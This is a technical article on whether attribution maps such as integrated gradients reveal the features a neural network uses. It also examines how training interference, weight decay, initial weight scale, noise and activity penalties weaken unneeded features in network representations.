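People usually rely on attribution maps to check whether a network uses a feature that its activations contain. Some researchers doubt that these maps can show this, and their objection goes beyond the choice of baseline. They argue that a bright region mostly reflects how the image looks, whatever the network has learned. If so, a dark region is poor evidence that the network has learned to ignore something.

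Much of the trust in these maps comes from cases where they seemed to expose a flaw. Clark and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that distinguished horses from cars. One of their maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, so the network appeared to be using it as a shortcut. But a method that highlights every watermark, whether or not the network uses it, would have produced the same map.

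### One watermark and three kinds of training

To find out whether that happens, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the *confounded* version, a pale, translucent logo covered part of the upper half of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the label. In the *balanced* version, half of each class had the logo, so it didn't help. The third version had no logos. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts. They then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the logo.

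They scored the pixels with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and computed

relative importance = (mean |score| over the watermark's pixels) / (mean |score| over all pixels)

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels scored no higher than average, and 2 means they scored twice the average. The table gives the values for integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs, and the networks' AUROC on three sets of test pictures.

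| Watermark in training | Relative importance, watermark visible | Relative importance, no watermark | AUROC, confounded pictures | AUROC, balanced pictures | AUROC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.85 | 1.11 | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each class | 1.68 | 1.04 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Never | 2.38 | 1.19 | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The AUROC values confirm that the networks had learned different things. Those trained on confounded pictures did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label, while the balanced networks did about equally well on all three sets. The maps barely reflect this difference. For integrated gradients, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 64% of the variance in relative importance, and the kind of training explained 11%. When Clark and colleagues compared only the confounded and balanced networks,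 it explained 2%. For the other four methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance, and whether it had been informative during training explained 2% or 3%.

Two calculations done without a network gave comparable values. Scoring each pixel by its brightness gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.40, and a simple edge-detecting filter gave it about 1.7, roughly the same as integrated gradients on the balanced networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much a part of the picture stands out through its brightness or contrast.

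The figure of 2% somewhat understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without a watermark. On the watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that about 11% of the variance depends on whether the watermark had been informative. That is still too little to diagnose a network from one picture, and the difference becomes clear only in averages over many. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a random map from the confounded networks would have higher relative importance than a random map from the balanced networks only about 69% of the time.

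The watermark's relative importance was highest in the networks trained without watermarks. This would mislead anyone who takes a high score as a sign that a network learned the feature in training. The score may still be correct about the output, since the watermark did disturb these networks, whose AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.871 on balanced ones.

The watermark's relative importance was 1.68 in the balanced networks, which were trained with an uninformative watermark, and 2.38 in networks trained without one. We would expect this difference if the balanced networks had learned to discount the watermark. But 1.68 is well above 1, so someone who had only a balanced network and its attribution map would probably conclude that the network relied on the watermark.

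The design made it hard for any network to score near 1. The translucent watermark covered part of the photograph, so a network that needed those pixels to recognise an animal could not ignore the area. Relative importance also uses absolute scores, so the watermark can score high even if its effects on the output cancel out. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one standard type of convolutional network, with default settings for each attribution method. They also note that they did not control the information in the animals themselves, which may have scored as high as the watermark or higher.

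### Brightness and the zero baseline

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But in both the confounded and the balanced networks, integrated gradients now gave the watermark area *less* relative importance when the watermark was visible. In the networks trained without watermarks, the watermark made no visible difference to the area's importance.

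For integrated gradients, this reversal comes from the software's default baseline of zero, which means black under the usual coding and white under the inverted one. A pale watermark is far from black but close to white, so it scores high in the first case and low in the second, even if the gradients have the same size. Two of the other methods still gave a visible watermark more importance after the inversion, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

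In the lightness study, Clark and colleagues separated 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation, and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, changing each picture as a whole. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The third version had no such changes. The networks trained on the confounded pictures relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced pictures.

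Darkening and brightening were equally common and equally informative, so a method that measured information about the label should have given them equal importance. Four of the five methods, including integrated gradients, instead gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever way the network had been trained. (The exception, an older method called deconvolution, raised the importance of lightness for both changes, and only in the confounded networks, which is the desired behaviour.)

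The zero baseline can again explain much of the result. The darkened pictures had an average lightness of 1/3 and the brightened ones 2/3, so equal gradients would make the lightness scores twice as high in the brightened pictures. Both experiments are strong evidence against comparing bright and dark regions of one map made with a zero baseline, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients with a baseline chosen to suit the question, which Clark and colleagues did not test.

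### Inputs that help without being informative

Even with a perfect baseline, a high score need not mean that an input has anything to do with the label. The input may be a suppressor variable, which the model uses only to cancel noise in another input. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and the model receives

*x*₁ = *y* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*

where *n* is noise that is independent of the label. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *y* exactly. Without *x*₂, the model would have to guess from *x*₁ alone. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of *x*₁ would match the label only about 63% of the time.

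With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score equal to its value and *x*₂ a score equal to minus its value:

| Label *y* | Noise *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The score of *x*₂ is large and does not differ between the labels. The model uses *x*₂ even though *x*₂ carries no information about *y*, so a large score does not imply such information. In the first row, setting *x*₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 4.

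Clark and colleagues cite Haufe and colleagues (2014) and Wilming and colleagues (2023) as showing that popular attribution methods systematically give importance to suppressors. They regard this as a failure, because people use the maps to look for shortcuts. Like Wilming and colleagues, they count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so by that standard *x*₂ should score zero.

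Whether that standard is right depends on the purpose. It would suit a doctor looking for signs of a disease, but it would be wrong for someone asking whether a network ignores *x*₂. The map looks the same for both purposes, which is a danger in practice. Clark and colleagues mention a model that predicts reoffending and includes race only to remove its influence from the other inputs. This may be legally and ethically desirable, yet a map would flag race just as it would in a model that discriminates. To separate the two cases, one can also test whether the input alone is associated with the label.

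Suppressors could easily occur in Alice's photographs. A dim room makes a cat's coat look darker, so her network could use the brightness of the wall behind the cat to correct for the lighting on its coat, even if cats and dogs are equally common indoors. The two-digit images do not have this problem at β = 0, because the right digit shares no noise with the left one.

Noise suppression does not explain the watermark results either. If it had been the main cause of the high scores, the watermark should have had more importance in the balanced networks, where subtracting it would have been useful, than in networks trained without watermarks, but it had less.

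### Features that could have been elsewhere

An earlier criticism concerns plain gradients, from which integrated gradients computes its scores. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) created BlockMNIST, a set of images that each consist of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines. The block on top is chosen at random.

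Both a ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. But the gradients were large in both blocks, as if the networks relied on the pattern as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues call the cause *feature leakage*. In other images, the digit sits where this image has the null block, so the network has to respond to strokes there. A small change to the null block therefore changes the output, which makes the gradient there large. As a result, the map for one image also marks the places where digits occur in other images.

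To test this explanation, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit. When the digit was at the bottom instead, these networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, little better than guessing. Their maps therefore correctly left the lower block dark, because the networks could barely use a digit there. The original networks' maps were correct in a similar sense, since those networks would have responded to a digit in the null block's place, but the maps were misleading about what determined the answer for a given image.

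A list of ten numbers shows how leakage arises. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ always equals the label. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, wherever the label is, and 0 for the last five. Shah and colleagues proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can also have gradients that are equally large in every position where the label could appear and zero everywhere else, even when training has separated the classes by the largest possible margin. So even with leakage, zero gradients can still mark the positions that are never useful.

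Integrated gradients would remove the leakage from this list, because each zero entry scores zero when the baseline is zero. BlockMNIST is harder because the null block contains white lines, which are not zero. In the supplement to their paper, Shah and colleagues report that integrated gradients and four other methods all highlighted the null block as well as the digit, for both networks. When the digit was always on top, integrated gradients highlighted only the digit.

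Integrated gradients can credit a block that the researchers could black out without changing the answer. A small function shows how. Let the output be min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), with *x*₁ = 2 for the digit, *x*₂ = 1 for the null block and a baseline of zero. Both inputs raise the output until it reaches its maximum of 1, a third of the way from the baseline to the full image, so their scores are 2/3 and 1/3. But removing *x*₂ from the full image changes nothing, since *x*₁ alone is enough to reach the maximum. The null block gets credit for its effect on faint versions of the image that the network would never receive in practice.

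Leakage largely disappeared in *adversarially robust* networks. To train such a network, researchers alter each image slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then train on the altered image. Both the gradients of these networks and the maps made with integrated gradients highlighted the digit and almost none of the null block.

Shah and colleagues could not derive exactly what robust training produces, but they proposed an answer for the list of ten numbers. Apart from a constant factor, the network would add up

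ReLU(3*x*ᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3*x*ᵢ − 1)

over the first five numbers. If *x*ᵢ is 0, both terms are zero and stay zero when *x*ᵢ changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. If *x*ᵢ is +1 or −1, one term is active and the gradient is 3. Only the number that carries the label gets a nonzero gradient. The thresholds make the network insensitive to small disturbances, which is what robust training rewards, and they also prevent leakage.

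Robust training does not help much with a network that already exists, because it produces a different network, usually one that is less accurate on ordinary images. The new network's attribution map applies only to that network.

### What the scores alone cannot settle

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, does not depend on any particular images. It treats reading a map as a hypothesis test, in which the user must answer a yes-or-no question about a model from the scores. The questions they consider include how a person's income affects the predicted risk of a loan default and whether an image model relies on a watermark.

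For complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients, the answer may be no better than a random guess. The theorem requires the model to come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

The idea behind this view is easiest to see when two inputs contribute separately to the output. Suppose the output is *x*₁ + *g*(*x*₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). By completeness, the score of *x*₂ is *g*(1) − *g*(0), whatever values *g* takes between 0 and 1.

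| *g*(*x*₂) | Score of *x*₂ | Effect of raising *x*₂ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ | 1 | Output rises |
| min(1, 2*x*₂) | 1 | No change |
| 4*x*₂ − 3*x*₂² | 1 | Output falls |

*x*₁ also scores 1 in all three cases, so the maps are identical. Any rule for reading the map therefore gives the same answer for all three models and is wrong for at least one. A user who has no other information about which model is in use cannot tell from the map whether a small increase in *x*₂ raises the output.

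Attribution maps can still answer some questions despite the theorem. For example, the nonzero score for *x*₂ correctly indicates that all three functions in the table depend on it. But completeness and linearity cannot establish that a map reveals a network's behaviour near an input, so anyone who claims this needs evidence about that kind of network. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that running the model on altered inputs can do better than integrated gradients.

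In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) make a related claim about correlated inputs. They argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others. For a collinear pair, they argue, either order is equally likely, and they recommend averaging scores over an ensemble. If they are right, this would matter most for the two-digit experiment at high β, where either digit could supply the answer. It would not affect the experiment at β = 0, where the digits are unrelated.

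### Randomised weights and retrained networks

These theorems do not establish how the maps behave on real networks, which researchers began to test systematically in the late 2010s. One approach is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 by randomising the network's weights or its training labels. According to Shah and colleagues, plain gradients passed these tests, but several methods that produce cleaner maps, including integrated gradients, failed because their maps of images stayed much the same.

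For integrated gradients, part of the reason is again the multiplication by distance from the baseline. If random weights produce average gradients of about the same size everywhere, the absolute scores form a noisy copy of the picture's brightness. The outline of a bird then remains visible even though the network has learned nothing about birds. A person may recognise the bird in the map and conclude that the network has learned to recognise it too. The test shows that a sensible-looking map is no evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because a random network's output also depends on the bird's pixels.

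Another approach is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much accuracy falls. But a network may fail on such pictures merely because they look strange. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues therefore removed the pixels from the training pictures as well, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. Shah and colleagues report that Hooker's team found several methods, including plain gradients, no better than random choice at identifying important pixels.

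Shah and colleagues refined this test by comparing two new networks, one trained on only the highest-scoring pixels and the other on only the lowest-scoring ones. If the scores are any good, the highest-scoring pixels should give better accuracy. For plain gradients, the result depended on the dataset:

| Images | Original network | Result for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | Fully connected | Highest-scoring pixels gave better accuracy |
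| Fashion MNIST, pictures of clothing | Fully connected | Mostly no better than a random ranking |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | *Lowest*-scoring pixels gave better accuracy when less than about 40% remained |
| ImageNet-10, photographs in ten classes | ResNet-18 | *Lowest*-scoring pixels gave better accuracy when less than about 40% remained |

With adversarially robust networks, the highest-scoring pixels gave better accuracy on all four datasets.

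Retraining tests assume that the new network learns the same features as the old one. This assumption can fail when the old network ignored useful features. Suppose the old network used a dog's face and ignored its equally informative legs. Removing the face from the images would hardly reduce the new network's accuracy, because that network could learn to use the legs. A map that correctly highlighted the face would then fail the test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge both the assumption and the problem with redundant features, and they built BlockMNIST partly so that they would know in advance where the useful information was.

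Removal tests also cannot settle the dispute about suppressors. Removing *x*₂ from the model *x*₁ − *x*₂ makes its answers worse, so methods that rate *x*₂ as important score better on such a test. Clark and colleagues, citing Wilming and colleagues, therefore reject these tests for judging whether a map can find shortcuts.

### Comparing maps from different networks

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to divide a change in a network's output among its inputs. Much of this criticism instead judges the scores by what each input reveals about the labels, which they cannot measure because the formula does not include the labels. A high score is therefore correct for a suppressor, and also for a watermark that changes the output of a network never trained on one.

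This reply would be of little use if the scores mostly reproduced the picture's brightness, but the two-digit experiment suggests that they do more than that. Mohamud and Brink found that Alice's convolutional network responded much more to the right half of an MNIST-MNIST image when the labels agreed. Salience alone cannot explain this, because the right half looks much the same at β = 0 and β = 1. Feature leakage cannot explain it either, because her digit is always on the left, just as the digit was always on top in the modified BlockMNIST images.

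The watermark experiment supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. For every method, Clark and colleagues found slightly higher relative importance when the watermark had been informative in training than when it had not. They tested all networks on the same pictures, so brightness cannot explain the difference. It makes sense that the two-digit maps differ more. At β = 1, the right digit always matches the label, whereas the watermark alone would give the correct answer only 80% of the time. At β = 0, Alice's network can ignore the right half completely.

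Comparing maps across training conditions therefore provides evidence about what training did, as long as the test pictures and the baseline stay the same. The comparison works best on averages over many pictures and several trained networks. Clark and colleagues averaged over both in their main comparison, but Mohamud and Brink describe no repeated training runs for their maps.

The reply does not justify drawing conclusions from a single map. Alice's fully connected network responded to the right half at β = 0, but the map alone could not distinguish real dependence from an effect of bright pixels. The evidence for real dependence was that the network's accuracy rose when the weights for the right half started at zero.

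Even a controlled comparison can be misread. In the watermark experiment, the watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained on images without it, so the scores do not rank the networks by how much they had learned to rely on it. A feature's score could drop because training has made the network ignore the feature, or only because other parts of the image now have a larger effect on the output. Relative importance cannot separate these explanations, because it divides by the average for the whole image.

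Most users have no second network to compare. Bob receives one network from Alice, and a hospital usually buys one finished product. To make the comparison, they would need the training data and a version of it with the feature's relation to the label changed.

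## What decides whether an unneeded feature is weakened during training

Hermann and Lampinen found that training made unneeded features harder to read, yet Panwar and colleagues could still read the background from a trained shape network with 92% accuracy. Training can weaken a feature because the feature disturbs the network's output, or because some other pressure, such as a penalty on large weights, acts on the whole network. Some of these pressures stop weakening a feature once it no longer affects the output, while others go on to remove it from the activations.

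### Interference with the predictions

Suppose a network has to predict a quantity *r*, and an unrelated input leaks into its prediction. Let ξ be that input's deviation from its average, *v* the weight that carries it into the hidden layer, and *c* the weight that carries it on to the output. If the prediction would otherwise be perfect, the output is *r* + *cv*ξ, and the average squared error is

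E[(*cv*ξ)²] = *c*²*v*²σ²

where σ² is the variance of ξ. Gradient descent in very small steps changes *v* at the rate −2*c*²σ²*v*, which gives

*v*(*t*) = *v*(0) exp(−2*c*²σ²*t*)

With *c* = 1, σ² = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 2% of the weight, so the weight halves about every 34 steps. If *c* is 0, the unrelated input never reaches the output, so *v* keeps its starting value throughout training.

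Samanta and colleagues prove a general version for a network that makes several predictions from several hidden units. Now *v* is a list of weights, one for each hidden unit, and the matrix *C*(*r*) describes how the hidden units affect the predictions. If ξ is independent of *r*, and everything except *v* stays fixed, the loss is

*L*(*v*) = *L*(0) + (σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*Hv*, where *H* = E[*C*(*r*)ᵀ*C*(*r*)]

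and *n* is the number of outputs. The proof takes a few lines. Let *a* be the list of errors that the network makes without the unrelated input. With that input, the total squared error is

‖*a*‖² + 2ξ*a*ᵀ*Cv* + ξ²‖*Cv*‖²

Since ξ is independent of the rest and averages zero, the middle term also averages zero. The last term is never negative, so on average an independent input can only add error. The resulting pressure to weaken that input does not depend on randomness in the updates, unlike the compression that the information bottleneck theory predicts.

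The theorem also implies that the parts of *v* that affect the predictions decay exponentially, while the rest stay as they are. In a variant of the toy network from the introduction, let the hidden units be *h*₁ = *a* + *s* and *h*₂ = *a* + ½*s*, where *a* again stands for the animal and *s* for the setting. Alice's output, *h*₁ + *h*₂, is 2*a* + 1.5*s*, so the setting disturbs it. The weights on *s* are (1, ½), which is the sum of (¾, ¾) and (¼, −¼). Only the first part affects the output, because the second cancels in the sum. Training removes the first part and leaves *h*₁ = *a* + ¼*s* and *h*₂ = *a* − ¼*s*. Alice's output is now 2*a*, but Bob can still recover *s* exactly by computing 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

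The room for unneeded features depends on the numbers of outputs and hidden units. In both of Mohamud and Brink's networks, the last hidden layer has 512 units and the output layer has ten. Ten weighted sums can respond to at most ten independent directions among 512, so at least 502 directions have no effect on the answer. In the autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues studied, 15 wanted outputs are computed from four hidden units, which probably leaves no room for an unneeded feature. If this is right, wide layers should preserve more unneeded features than narrow ones. Hermann and Lampinen, whose AlexNet had only 29 units in its last layers, left that question open.

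This is deduced from a theorem with strict conditions. In real training, the output weights change along with *v*, and Alice's loss is not a squared error. With ReLU units, the result holds only while the unrelated input does not affect which units are active.

If ξ is instead correlated with the network's remaining errors, the middle term no longer vanishes, and some nonzero *v* lowers the loss. Alice's network can therefore lower its loss by using the right digit when the labels agree, especially if it often misclassifies the left one. If its errors were already zero, the right digit would have nothing to correct, just as *x*₂ gained no weight in the two-input model without a penalty.

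### A feature hidden behind a threshold

Samanta and colleagues began with a network whose representation training could not change. Their autoencoder compresses 16 inputs into four hidden numbers, then rebuilds the inputs through a ReLU. Each input is independently zero 90% of the time and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. Two of the inputs, A and B, enter the hidden layer along the same axis in opposite directions, so a linear edit that deletes B's contribution also deletes A's.

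This arrangement was chosen by hand, but it can also arise by itself. In 1,200 networks that learned their own encoders (the compressing half), A and B ended up almost opposite in 5.4% of runs where they occurred independently and 48.3% of runs where they never occurred together.

With the encoder fixed throughout, the researchers first trained the output layer to rebuild everything and then added a penalty on B's output. The penalty did not require silence. If the true value of B is *t* and the output is *y*, the two terms of the loss that involve *y* are

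(*y* − *t*)²/16 + *y*²

and their sum is smallest at *y* = *t*/17. Shrinking the output to a seventeenth would have left the ranking of inputs unchanged, and with it the AUROC. Training overshot this solution and pushed B's output to zero for almost every input. A ReLU passes no gradient back when its input is negative, so a network that reaches this state can easily get stuck there. The lowest possible loss is therefore an unreliable guide to what training will do to a feature.

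As in the results from the introduction, restoring the constant added to B's output undid much of the suppression. Across 100 networks, it raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. The weighted sum behind the output still rose when B was present, but the constant had fallen so low that their total stayed below zero. Restoring the constant let the sum affect the output again, though it could not improve how the sum ranked the inputs. With the constant restored and the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

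Part of the shortfall arises because A and B share an axis. The hidden layer receives only B minus A, so an input with A at 0.3 and no B makes the same contribution as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, and no output layer can distinguish them.

The researchers also tried to repair the network by replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which turned the hidden negative sums into large positive outputs. B's output came back, but it was even larger when only A was present, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. The output's return therefore did not mean that the network recognised B again.

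How well the bias repair works depends on the design of the network. When Samanta and colleagues added a second trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, the repair raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, the repair raised it from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, there was nothing to repair, because B's output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before. Its typical size fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851.

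### Training only the other outputs

Freezing the encoder guaranteed that B would survive in the hidden layer, so the experiments in which the encoder could change were more informative. In those, B became almost unreadable to a linear probe, as the introduction described. B weakened more when the encoder learned faster. The norm of B's encoder weights fell from 0.200 to 0.162 when the encoder's learning rate was a hundredth of the output layer's, to 0.013 when it was a tenth, and to 0.002 when the two rates were equal.

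Either the penalty on B's output or interference with the other 15 outputs could have caused this. To separate the two, Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks whose B output they had already suppressed, unfroze the encoders, and trained each network further in three ways. The table gives the length of B's encoder weights and the AUROC of two kinds of probe, one linear and one built from decision trees.

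| Further training | Length of B's weights | Linear probe | Tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs shrank B's weights by a factor of 80, even though the loss did not include B's own output. Training B's output alone, with the penalty included, shrank them by only 12% on average. This difference is good evidence for interference. The first case is also the closest match to Alice's setup at β = 0, since the right digit enters her network, has no output of its own and is independent of everything she wants to predict.

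The 0.2000 in the third row is unchanged, as expected, because weights on an input that is always zero get no gradient. The row is useful as a control because the linear probe's score fell there too, from 0.867 to 0.702. It fell because the weights on the other inputs changed and made B harder to separate from them. Only the remaining drop, from 0.702 to 0.508, is due to B's presence during training.

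The tree-based probe could still detect some of B, but adding noise a tenth as large as the typical hidden activation before suppression lowered its AUROC from 0.718 to 0.506, which is close to chance. The probe may have relied on the sparsity of the inputs. In 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of cases, none of the other 15 inputs is present, so the hidden layer is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A probe that used only this difference, and guessed in all other cases, would score about 0.68. Photographs are never empty in this way, so a weakened feature may be harder to detect in networks that process them than it was in this experiment.

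Samanta and colleagues used a tiny network and artificial data, and the feature they studied is a single known input. They do not claim that large language models lose features in the same way. Their theorem treats as constant some quantities that change during real training, so it explains the ablation but does not predict its exact course. Unlike in Alice's case, their networks first learned to report B and only later had to do without it.

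### Weight decay and Alice's starting weights

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Because it also acts on weights that have no effect on the output, it could in principle remove the parts of unneeded features that interference leaves in place. But training in the two-digit experiment was too short for weight decay to have much effect.

Alice trained with a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. (The schedule that starts at 0.3 was for Bob's retraining.) She made 15 passes through 60,000 images in batches of 256, which is 235 updates per pass and 3,525 in all. Momentum carries nine tenths of each update over into the next, so a steady pull eventually acts as if the learning rate were ten times as high, or 0.01. Each update then multiplies a weight that receives no other pull by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995, and over the whole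 of training

0.999995³⁵²⁵ ≈ 0.983

The weight loses less than 2% of its size. Halving it would take about 139,000 updates, or 590 passes through the data. These figures follow from the published settings and the standard form of weight decay, though Mohamud and Brink do not give them.

Even a loss of 2% overstates the effect on Alice's fully connected network. Its hidden layers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's incoming sum to a standard spread over the batch. If all of a unit's weights shrink by the same percentage, the rescaling cancels the change. Weight decay can therefore weaken the right half only relative to the left, because training keeps restoring the weights on the left while those on the right shrink.

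Decay alone therefore cannot have erased Alice's random starting weights, which fits Mohamud and Brink's explanation for Bob's success at β = 0. But those weights cannot be the only cause of that success, because Bob did about as well when the first-layer weights for the right half started at zero.

If Alice had used Bob's schedule, the same weight decay would instead have shrunk an untouched weight by about 83%. The shrinkage depends on the product of the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of updates, so papers that report on unneeded features should give all three.

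### Shared filters

Interference can shrink a weight only if the weight does more harm than good. In Alice's convolutional network, the same filters process both halves of the image, so weakening a filter's response to the right digit would also weaken its response to the left one and make the network's answers worse.

The first fully connected layer is the first layer with separate weights for the two halves of the image, so it is the first in which Alice's training can simply reduce the weights on the right half. Before it come six convolutional layers, with a pooling step after every second one that halves the height and width of the grid. If the convolutions themselves preserve the grid's size, an image of 32 by 64 pixels becomes a grid of 4 by 8 positions, with 1,024 filter responses at each. The fully connected layer has a different weight for each response at each position.

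Mohamud and Brink also cite shared weights as one reason Bob can succeed with a convolutional network when the tasks are unrelated. But weight sharing explains only how information about the right digit gets through the convolutional layers. When Bob retrains only the output layer, that information must also survive two fully connected layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, where Alice's training could have removed it. It may survive there because many directions in those layers have no effect on the ten outputs.

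This argument is inferred from the architecture, since Mohamud and Brink did not measure what each layer retains. The separation may also begin earlier than the argument assumes. Islam and colleagues found that convolutional networks encode considerable information about absolute position, so a late filter could respond differently on the two sides. Sharing filters should protect the right digit best when both halves come from the same dataset, because a filter tuned to blurry house numbers may be of little use for thin white strokes on black. Probing for the right digit after each layer, before and after Alice's training, would test both points.

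In the photographs of cats and dogs, the animal and its setting can each appear anywhere in the picture, so even the fully connected layers have to separate them by content rather than position. If a texture detector responds to both fur and grass, the network may not be able to weaken the response to grass without also weakening the response to fur.

### The size of the starting weights

The size of a network's starting weights affects how much training changes them, and so how much training can suppress a feature. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, studied this by training a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units on points in *d* dimensions. Each point's label depended only on its first coordinate, and was negative inside a band and positive outside it.

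Paccolat and colleagues controlled the scale of the network's output, which has the same effect as starting from large or small weights. If the scale is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the weights stay close to their random starting values. This is called *lazy training*. If the scale is very small, the weights have to grow a lot before the network fits anything, which is called *feature learning*. To measure suppression, they divided the typical size of the first-layer weights on the relevant coordinate by the typical size of those on the irrelevant ones.

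In lazy training, the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights did not rise, so the irrelevant coordinates were not suppressed. In feature learning, it rose in proportion to √*p*, where *p* is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples would double it. Early in training, the relevant weights grow because their coordinates are related to the label, while the irrelevant weights grow only because of chance correlations in the training set, which shrink as 1/√*p*. Both kinds of weight eventually grow exponentially at the same rate, so the irrelevant ones stay smaller by a factor of about √*p*.

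As the relevant weights grow, the irrelevant ones become smaller relative to them, but they do not decay towards zero as they do in the interference theorem. If nothing adds noise, Bob can recover an irrelevant coordinate by scaling it up.

The suppression helps the network with its own task. In ten dimensions, the theory predicts that the error falls with the amount of training data *p* as *p*^−0.36 in lazy training and as *p*^−0.68 in feature learning, so ten times as much data would divide the error by about 2.3 and 4.8 respectively. The simulations were consistent with these rates. When Paccolat and colleagues squeezed the irrelevant coordinates by the same factor before training, a lazy network did almost as well as one that learned features. This suggests that most of the advantage of feature learning on this problem comes from suppression.

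A 16-layer convolutional network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even showed similar signs. This task makes much of a digit's identity unnecessary, since a 3 and a 7 get the same label. In a plot of the two main components of the last hidden layer, the images fell close to a single curve. But a separate estimate put the layer's effective dimension at about six, so the network had not reduced the images to odd or even alone. This evidence is indirect, because this part of the study did not test whether the digit's identity was still readable.

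It is unclear which regime Alice's networks were in. An easy, rough check for the fully connected network would be to compare the sizes of its first-layer weights on the left and right halves at β = 0. A ratio near 1 on MNIST-MNIST would mean that training had hardly suppressed the right half in that layer.

### Noise and the cost of activity

The pressures described so far all act on weights. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues added two pressures that brains also face: noise in the units and a penalty for being active. They trained recurrent networks, in which the activations at one moment feed into the next, on a task designed for monkeys. A colour appears first, followed by a shape that is either thick or thin. The combination of colour and shape determines whether a reward follows, and the width never matters.

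The loss combined errors about the reward with a penalty on the squared activations over the whole trial. The researchers tried five levels of noise and five strengths of penalty, and trained ten networks of 50 units for each combination. Nearly all combinations produced accurate networks, except when noise and penalty were both high. But a linear probe could decode the width well only when both were low. Networks that are equally good at a task can therefore differ widely in how much irrelevant information they carry.

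The probes' accuracy never fell to chance while the shape was on the screen. Stroud and colleagues think this is probably because it is hard for a recurrent network to suppress its inputs strongly.

To see what each pressure does, they analysed a simpler linear model. Let *R* be the strength of the response to the relevant feature and *U* the strength of the response to the irrelevant one. Let *q* be the overlap between the two patterns of activity, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. With noise of standard deviation σ in each unit, the accuracy of the best linear readout rises with

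(*R*²/2σ²) × [1 − *q*²*U*²/(4σ² + *U*²)]

If *q* is 0, the irrelevant feature does not reduce accuracy, however strong the response to it. The network can then keep the feature in directions that the readout does not use, as in the interference theorem. If *q* is ½ and *U* is 2σ, the expression in brackets falls to 0.875, so reducing either the overlap or the response improves accuracy.

The penalty on activity contains the term *U*²/4 and does not depend on *q*, so it penalises an irrelevant feature even when the feature causes no interference. In the trained networks, too, the strength of the response to width depended mainly on this penalty. Interference alone can leave an unused feature in the activations, whereas a penalty on activity also pushes it out.

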